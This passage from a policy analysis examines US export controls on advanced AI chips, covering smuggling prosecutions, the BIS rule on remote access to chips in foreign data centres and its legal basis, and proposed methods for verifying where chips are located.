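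Even at the low end of the CNAS estimate, sellers would have failed to stop 10,000 chips in a year. Some buyers resell chips after passing every reasonable check, so this would not prove that the sellers were careless. Court cases show more clearly where the checks fail.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded the company, Chang managed its Taiwan office and Sun was an outside contractor.

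Prosecutors allege that from 2024 the group arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, intending them for China. They say brokers then forwarded the servers to Chinese buyers, and the defendants used false records and dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's auditors and the US government. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. If a quarter of those reached China in 2024, they alone would exceed the low end of the CNAS estimate for that year.

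The Southeast Asian company did not need a licence for its purchases. Liaw allegedly urged one of its executives in January 2025 to speed up orders before a planned licence requirement took effect that May. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that about a fifth of the shipments by value left in a few weeks shortly before the deadline. A seller should ask about a rush of orders before a new rule, though it does not prove diversion, since honest buyers also want to avoid delays.

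Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and that Liaw denies the charges. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not establish that the other two are guilty. Super Micro faces no charges. According to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, the company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers unaware of the alleged scheme.

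If the allegations are true, the people best placed to recognise the red flags were helping the buyer hide them. A longer questionnaire would have achieved little, because the defendants could have supplied the answers. An inspector who tested whether the servers worked would have had a better chance of detecting the deception than one who counted machines or read serial numbers.

The customer also provided one in every 20 dollars of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to a calculation in The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Sales on that scale justify far more checking than an ordinary order, but also give the seller a strong financial reason to accept the customer's answers.

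### The Megaspeed investigation

The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, gives the official chronology:

- In 2024, Commerce began investigating possible diversion of chips.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for sales records.
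- In June 2025, officials inspected Megaspeed's site with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list.
- The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.
- On 17 November 2026, the two departments published the statement.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

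Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, summarises an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation. It found that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia processors and allegedly either let Chinese companies use them or sent them to China. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still headquartered in China when Megaspeed bought controlled chips, those sales would have needed a licence under the headquarters test. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

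A later *New York Times* report said a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* adds that the chips may have come from other sellers or from Nvidia itself. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship. If that is correct, the government shares responsibility for the continued supply. If other sellers supplied the chips, Nvidia's refusal to sell had little effect because those sellers did not refuse too.

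Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated security warnings. Investigators may have good reasons to keep evidence secret before a trial, but doing so can leave server makers with no warning to act on. With a public listing, every seller would have known to stop selling to Megaspeed, whereas Nvidia's internal list directly bound only Nvidia.

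The joint statement also says prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Commerce claims an 18-fold rise in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration. One or two large settlements could account for most of that increase, so it is a poor measure of how often smugglers get caught.

### Rewards for people inside the company

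A salesperson or warehouse worker may notice false records long before an inspector does. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would encourage such people to report them by paying 10% to 30% of the fines collected to anyone whose original information led to a successful case. On a penalty the size of Bosch's, that would be about $3.6 million to $10.9 million.

BIS would have to open a secure reporting website within 120 days of the bill becoming law and start a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It would update the whistleblower every 30 days during the investigation. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees who lawfully reported a violation. Federal employees could not claim an award for information they gathered as part of their jobs.

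The rewards would work best against large companies, which can pay large fines. Because the award depends on the money the government collects, an employee of a front company with empty bank accounts might expose a major scheme and receive almost nothing. Such employees may also live abroad, where American protection against dismissal is of little use. Generous awards could also attract weak tips, but because an award requires a successful case, people have less reason to report everything than banks do under the rules Takáts studied.

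The Senate has passed the whistleblower bill, but the House apparently had not voted on it as of December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three other chip bills in the Senate version of the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, but does not mention this one. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before the new members take office on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

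### Nvidia's limit on rentals to Chinese companies

Nvidia has begun to question its customers about renting chips to Chinese companies, a practice that export law long left unrestricted. In November 2026, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their graphics processors to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not respond to its request for comment. The *Financial Times* had earlier reported that Nvidia told data-centre customers verbally to reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese clients in future contracts, according to UA.News' *Nvidia will not sell chips to clients renting out more than 50%*.

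A percentage is a poor way to limit access to computing power. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to a Chinese developer, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, while a provider with 1,000 chips could not rent out 501. The percentage may make more sense as a test of whether a data centre exists mainly to serve Chinese customers, but several providers could each stay just below it and serve the same developer.

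On 26 November, a week after the remote access rule took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) described a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. This is stricter than the rule, which allows some of these rentals. A seller that cannot easily measure how a customer divides its capacity may find it cheaper to refuse than to check, even though refusing also turns away lawful business.

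## Licences for renting out chips remotely

US export law now makes sellers of Nvidia chips partly responsible for who rents the chips after a sale. For years the law did not restrict such rentals, because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity is not an export. A developer in Shanghai could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there without moving the chips.

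The advice became much more important once BIS restricted sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026), which attributes much of the demand to data centres serving Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but a company that could rent them lawfully had less reason to smuggle them.

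In November 2025, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, an AI company based in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the chips for about $100 million. INF Tech would have needed a US licence to buy them itself, but Indosat did not need one, and most exporters understood the rules to allow the rental.

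### When a supplier needs a licence

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, adds a section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer goods under this section when four things are true:

- The goods are advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
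- The data centre gives "covered companies" access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or will do so.
- The exporter knows this, in the EAR's broad sense of knowledge.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, as in the headquarters test of October 2023. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips in a group. National Law Review has calculated how many chips would exceed the threshold.

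| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

INF Tech's 32 racks would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. BIS will consider licence applications for remote rentals case by case, and none of the EAR's usual licence exceptions applies. BIS still presumes it will refuse most chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these companies may find it easier to rent chips abroad than to buy them there.

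### What 12 million TPP can do

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of leading developers. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, chips with that combined speed would need about 10.6 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and about one year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

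So the threshold is not the point at which a customer could train a leading model in a reasonable time. But a capable developer can do a lot with less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 chips could supply those hours in about five months.

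The same cluster could also run a finished model for many people. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly 74 billion operations to produce one. Even at 10% utilisation, the cluster could produce about a million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 simultaneous replies at 25 tokens a second each.

BIS justifies the rule by citing both the training and the running of advanced models, which it fears could help covered countries develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The low threshold suits this wider aim better than it would suit a rule aimed only at leading training runs. It also provides a margin for customers who may rent from several data centres, where no single operator sees the total. The drawback is that BIS will have to consider licences for many companies that are far from the frontier. 758 H100s need about one megawatt before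 cooling, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

### How to add up the capacity

The rule counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. The link can be digital, so the data centres may be in different countries.

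This makes it difficult to train a large model on many small rentals. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a Chinese developer would need about 43 data centres, each providing just under 12 million TPP. It would have to connect them to train one model, and doing so could make them linked data centres. It could still use unconnected sites for separate jobs, such as answering different groups of users.

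The BIS rule also does not clearly settle whether a data centre operator must add together the computing power it rents to unrelated customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would add them up, and might then turn away the eighth company.

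The threshold also measures capacity regardless of how long a rental lasts, so it is a poor guide to how much computation a customer can perform when rental periods vary. A covered company that rents 8,000 H100s for one day has access to more than ten times the threshold but can perform only about 2.7 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation. A company that rents 750 chips for a year stays below the threshold but can perform more than 30 times as many operations.

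### What the seller must find out

A chip seller now has to look beyond its own customer. If it wants to show that it did not know of a forbidden use, BIS expects it to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and to be able to produce it later. The checks must establish whether people or companies in covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. National Law Review quotes BIS as saying that it included control to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

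If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, and the seller ships without resolving this red flag, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Ordinarily, BIS would need evidence that the seller was aware of a high probability of wrongdoing. Here, the missing information can take the place of that evidence, and the seller must show why it was entitled to proceed.

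In some cases, the checks must also cover the companies that the renter works for or supplies. Suppose a server maker sells to a data centre in Japan, which rents 2,000 H100s to a Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's explanation of the rule covers this arrangement if the developer trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to one. The last category could be very broad. If the developer sells access to its chatbot to businesses worldwide, one customer in Beijing might be enough to raise the question of whether the rule applies, even if that customer uses only a tiny part of the chips' capacity.

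The server maker has no contract with the developer or its customers, so it must rely on information from the data centre. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that data centre operators may need to amend existing contracts to get this information. They would have to ask the developer to disclose who its customers are, which the developer may regard as a trade secret.

The presumption works well against data centre operators who refuse to answer, but not against those who lie. BIS has not required the seller to check whether the names on a customer list match the people who log in. A dishonest operator can therefore supply records that look complete, as the defendants allegedly did in the Super Micro case, while an honest operator with incomplete records may have more trouble buying chips.

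Jones Day explains that even if a sale needs no licence, the seller must tell the buyer that the buyer will need one if it later provides covered companies with computing power above the threshold. The buyer then cannot easily claim that it did not know about the requirement.

### When the chips stay but the customer changes

Section 744.24 also applies to companies that already have the chips. For example, a Japanese data centre that bought 4,000 H200s for local customers would need a licence before renting 800 of them to a developer in Beijing a year later. The chips would stay in the same racks, but BIS regards the new use as a "transfer (in-country)". The requirement applies whether the operator imported the chips or bought them from a local dealer.

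American companies receive no general exemption for their foreign data centres. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but BIS has ruled out that exemption where the seller has reason to know of a use that section 744.24 restricts.

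Operators that already served covered companies when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. An operator that continues to serve these companies without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means it may have trouble buying more chips.

The deadline raises two legal problems. It applies to operators that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, but BIS does not define "significant" here, although the term probably means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale also points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition the licence would lift. For example, if an operator rented chips to a Chinese company in October and still rents the same chips to it in March, the operator has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used.

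### The exception for recommendation systems

Operators do not need a licence under section 744.24 to provide computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, videos or advertisements for each user. A Chinese-owned shopping app could use any number of chips in Malaysia to choose which shoes to show its customers. BIS considers this use less dangerous than training or running advanced AI models.

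The exception applies only to systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. If the shopping app's owner also used the chips to train a chatbot, it would lose the exception.

An operator would struggle to tell whether this had happened. Even if power readings showed that a customer was training a model, they might not show which kind, since companies train recommendation systems as well as chatbots. The operator would have to inspect the customer's software or trust its description. Large Chinese internet companies have both kinds of system, so the difficulty could become one of the rule's weakest points.

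### BIS's reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also announced that some rentals had needed a licence for years. The headquarters test of October 2023 requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another covered country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS writes that this test "is not, and has never been limited" to deliveries to such companies. In its view, the test also covers chips for a foreign data centre if such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the data centre's total compute.

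The two tests overlap but measure different things. The table applies both tests to data centres that contain only H100s and rent some of them to one Chinese company.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share | Licence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | 40% | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | Under the 2023 test |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | 75% | Under both tests |
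| 100,000 | 10,000 | 158 million | 10% | Under section 744.24 |

The 50% test probably explains the limit that Nvidia reportedly set for its customers. It may also worry cloud providers that rent out whole machines and give a single customer complete control of each one. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) says BIS's reading may raise questions about renting these "bare-metal" servers to Chinese users.

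If BIS is right, sellers may already have broken the law. BIS tells companies that violated the 2023 rule to submit a voluntary disclosure. If INF Tech used more than half of the compute at the Indonesian data centre, the $100 million sale would have needed a licence, and the maximum civil penalty would be about $200 million. A seller that believed the deal was lawful must now decide whether to report a sale it may not consider a violation.

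BIS has a reasonable textual argument. "For" can mean "on behalf of", and an exporter that ships chips to Indonesia solely so that a Chinese company can use them has shipped them for that company in an ordinary sense. BIS (2023) said its revised controls were meant to restrict China's access to technology for military modernisation, and a rental contract can defeat that purpose almost as well as a sale.

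However, the 2023 rule did not expressly cover computing power delivered as a service, and BIS had told the public for years that such services fell outside the EAR. When it published the rule, BIS also asked for comments on how to deal with Chinese companies' use of rented computing power, which suggests it did not think it had already banned the largest rentals. A company also could not have derived the 50% figure from the phrase "for an entity".

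Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. Both firms advise companies that could face penalties, but some supporters of the rule appear to have read the old law the same way. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". This suggests he did not think BIS had banned such rentals in 2023, since they would then have been violations.

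### Licences for five countries

The rule now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips and servers to, or move them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight says that sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless they involve only companies that the US government has already approved.

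Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says BIS will judge applications for the five countries case by case, considering how effective each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. An honest Malaysian company could therefore have more trouble getting chips if its government enforces the rules poorly.

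Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence, but the supplier must send BIS monthly reports with details of the products. This gives American cloud providers an advantage over local competitors. For example, Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for that destination, while a Malaysian company would need one. Microsoft would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it planned to provide covered companies with computing power above the threshold.

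The reports could be as useful to BIS as the licences. If a supplier reports 5,000 chips for an American company's data centre in Thailand, inspectors know what they should find there. BIS previously had no comparable monthly record of sales that needed no licence. The reports describe the products supplied, but BIS would need other evidence to find out who uses them.

### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

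A company that can neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. The remote access rule tightens the January 2025 foundry rule by giving foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls.

A chip designer without individual approval from BIS must qualify as "authorised", and Holland & Knight notes that it can do so only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country belonging to one of two partner groups. Israel is in neither group, although it is a US ally with a large chip-design industry, so an Israeli company without individual approval will need a licence before a foundry can deliver certain advanced chips.

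BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using designers in third countries to gain access to foundries such as TSMC. A rule based on headquarters is easy for a foundry to apply, but it delays honest designers based outside the approved countries and does not catch a front company based in one of them.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The remote access rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the total amount of computing power in most of the world, whoever the customers were.

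Miller & Chevalier explains that the rule put countries into three tiers. Close allies were in the top tier, most other countries were in the middle, and China and other arms-embargoed countries were at the bottom, where BIS would refuse licences by default. Between 2025 and 2027, each middle-tier country could normally receive up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt. Data-centre operators could get approval for larger amounts if they met security requirements.

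The new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the old allowance for small orders, and WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed it. But the figures are hard to compare, because the old allowance limited what a customer could buy and the new threshold limits what a data centre can provide to covered companies. For example, a company in Switzerland, which was in the middle tier, would have exceeded the old allowance if it wanted 10,000 H100s, even if all its customers were Swiss. It can now buy them without a licence, as long as it does not rent too many to covered companies.

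BIS thus replaced a limit on how many chips could be exported with a limit on which customers could use them. A quantity limit is easier to enforce, since BIS can add up shipments without knowing who uses the chips. The new approach interferes less with foreign companies that have no covered customers, but it depends much more on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. BIS also dropped the Diffusion Rule's controls on the weights of advanced models, so section 744.24 restricts using chips to train a model for a covered company but not exporting the finished model.

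### Data centres inside the United States

A covered company that cannot rent enough chips in Malaysia may still be able to rent them in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the text of the rule does not cover rentals from facilities in the United States.

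This is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. If 12 million TPP in Indonesia could help a Chinese developer train a dangerous model, the same amount in Virginia could too. In 2024, BIS proposed identity checks that would have covered foreign customers of American cloud providers, but it apparently never finalized them.

There are some practical reasons to treat domestic data centres differently. American courts can order them to hand over records, and investigators can visit without a foreign government's permission. Chips in the United States are also less likely to end up in China. But none of this helps officials who do not know there is anything to investigate. The limits of export law probably explain the gap better than a judgement that domestic rentals are safe.

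### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the government power over "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items", meaning commodities, software or technology. The Act separately allows controls on Americans' activities that support certain dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. It does not mention remote access or cloud computing.

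Critics can point to BIS's conduct as evidence that it lacked the power. BIS had advised that computing capacity was outside the EAR, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to technology that foreign adversaries use through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale infers that BIS supported the bill because it thought it needed a change in the law.

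That inference is plausible but not conclusive. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, because a clear statute makes lawsuits less likely. The Senate may also have had many reasons not to vote on the bill.

BIS says its rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls and that it regulates what happens to physical goods. The government has long required licences for ordinary goods when the exporter knows the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles. BIS treats supplying covered companies with computing power as another such purpose. ECRA also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, which supports BIS's argument when a data centre takes on a new Chinese customer.

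In January 2026, BIS had used a less controversial way to control remote access. Its Federal Register notice on H200 sales to China made the buyer's KYC procedures a condition of the licence. A company agrees to such conditions when it accepts a licence, whereas section 744.24 can also bind a data centre that bought its chips without a licence.

The strength of BIS's case therefore depends on the transaction:

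| Transaction | BIS's legal position |
|---|---|
| A seller ships chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese developer | Strong: the seller exports an item for a forbidden end use |
| A data centre with chips already installed takes on a Chinese customer | Arguable: BIS must show that the rental changes the end use or end user |
| A data centre continues to serve an existing Chinese customer | Weak: no item moves and its use does not change |
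| A seller shipped chips in 2024 for a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company | Uncertain: BIS relies on a reading that it announced two years later |

The rule also had unusual origins. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue it. BIS has to interpret and enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote, although such a division does not make the rule unlawful.

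### What a court could review

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. Previously, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The decision would seem to help a company that challenged the remote access rule, since BIS relies on a broad reading of "transfer".

However, the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. ECRA exempts export controls from most of that law. BIS could therefore put the rule into force before receiving comments, which are due by 19 January 2027, and a company cannot bring the usual lawsuit to have it struck down. The company could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but courts seldom accept the second argument.

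A company would have a better opportunity to challenge BIS's reading of the law if it were prosecuted. The court would have to decide what the law prohibited before convicting it, and would probably apply the reasoning of *Loper Bright* to ECRA. The company could also argue that it had no fair warning. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts can defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, but not if that reading would unfairly surprise people who relied on an earlier one. BIS's claim about the 2023 rule looks vulnerable on this point, given the agency's earlier advice.

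No court appears to have ruled on these questions, and the companies with the strongest arguments may never raise them. An Indonesian data centre operator that sued BIS would still need licences for its next order of chips, and BIS could put it on the Entity List without a trial. Most operators will therefore lose less by dropping a Chinese customer than by winning a case.

Congress could settle the main dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS a clearer basis for regulating rentals. Congress has also considered the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026. That bill would let Congress block licences for advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. It would also make it easier for trusted American companies that meet security conditions to send chips to their own data centres abroad.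 Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, so BIS's power to regulate a rental still depends on whether the rental counts as an export or a transfer.

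## Verifying where chips are

US export rules depend heavily on where a chip is, but sellers have had few ways to find out after delivery. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called this gap a key technical problem for enforcement, because at the time nobody could know an exported chip's location or owner. Nvidia has since developed software that can estimate where its chips are, and Congress may soon require checks that advanced chips have not gone to China.

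### How a chip can prove that it is nearby

An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. To check the chip's location, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

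The signal has to travel to the chip and back, and no signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal travels only through fibre.

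| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

The limit at the speed of light is the safer one, because part of the route might use radio, which is faster than fibre.

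In practice, cables do not run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the landmark, the cable between them is 450 km long, and signing and network equipment add 3 milliseconds. The reply takes 7.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,125 km of the landmark. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, but they cannot make it look closer.

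Whether such a limit is useful depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the rest of mainland China, but the chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. To rule out China for a data centre in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be in or near the city.

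A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because distance or a busy network could cause it. An effective rule would therefore require the owner to show that each chip is near an approved landmark, rather than requiring officials to show that it is in China. An owner who deliberately slowed the replies would then fail the check.

Using several landmarks together can locate a chip more precisely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that use past measurements from each landmark to find the chip's most likely location. These methods assume that the network behaves normally, so an unusually fast connection could make the result wrong. The speed-of-light limit is less precise but does not depend on that assumption.

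### What the check needs and what it misses

A network of landmarks would be cheap by chip industry standards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At the earlier assumed price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, the highest annual figure would buy about 31 servers.

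The key must stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for keys would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. The landmarks need protection too, because an attacker who controlled one could record false times. An owner might also try to reinstall older chip software that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but probably not enough.

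The chip must also be switched on and connected to a network. A chip diverted during shipping, before anyone installs it, will never produce a suspicious reading. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that assigns each chip to a location. Officials could then also notice chips that never report.

Some chips will stop reporting for innocent reasons. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 3,000 stopped reporting in one week, officials would have good reason to ask why. Checks also need to be frequent, since an owner checked only once a year could move the chips the day after passing.

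Even a perfect location check shows only that a chip is near a landmark, not who is using it. The Blackwell chips that INF Tech arranged to use in Indonesia would have passed, even though the developer was in Shanghai. Location checks therefore help against smuggling, but controlling remote access still depends on know-your-customer checks.

There is little evidence that the method works on a large scale. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype for the H100 but call it "rudimentary" and give no accuracy figures. Nobody seems to have published error rates from a large commercial data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that this kind of location tracking would take two to four years to develop. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald estimated about one year.

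### Inspections and returned chips

Officials can also check locations without relying on the chips' replies, by sending an inspector to a data centre to compare the serial numbers on the machines with export records. But people can forge labels. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first check and a signed reply from a working chip as confirmation, which a dummy server couldn't provide because it has no key.

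Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones, but a dishonest company could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Inspectors also need to know which sites to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. Similarly, inspecting a chip buyer's data centre may show that chips are missing but not where they went.

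Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This can work with a fairly small sample. Suppose a company has secretly sent 200 of its 1,000 chips to China. If officials ask for 10 chips, there is about an 11% chance that they choose none of the missing ones. If they ask for 20, the chance falls to about 1%. But if only 50 chips are missing, a request for 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

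This method would also require BIS to have a list of which company holds each chip, and embassies to have secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. BIS has limited resources even for its present work. The Trump administration asked Congress to give the agency $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

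### How the Chip Security Act changed

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and lawmakers have since weakened it considerably.

The original Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed audits and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks.

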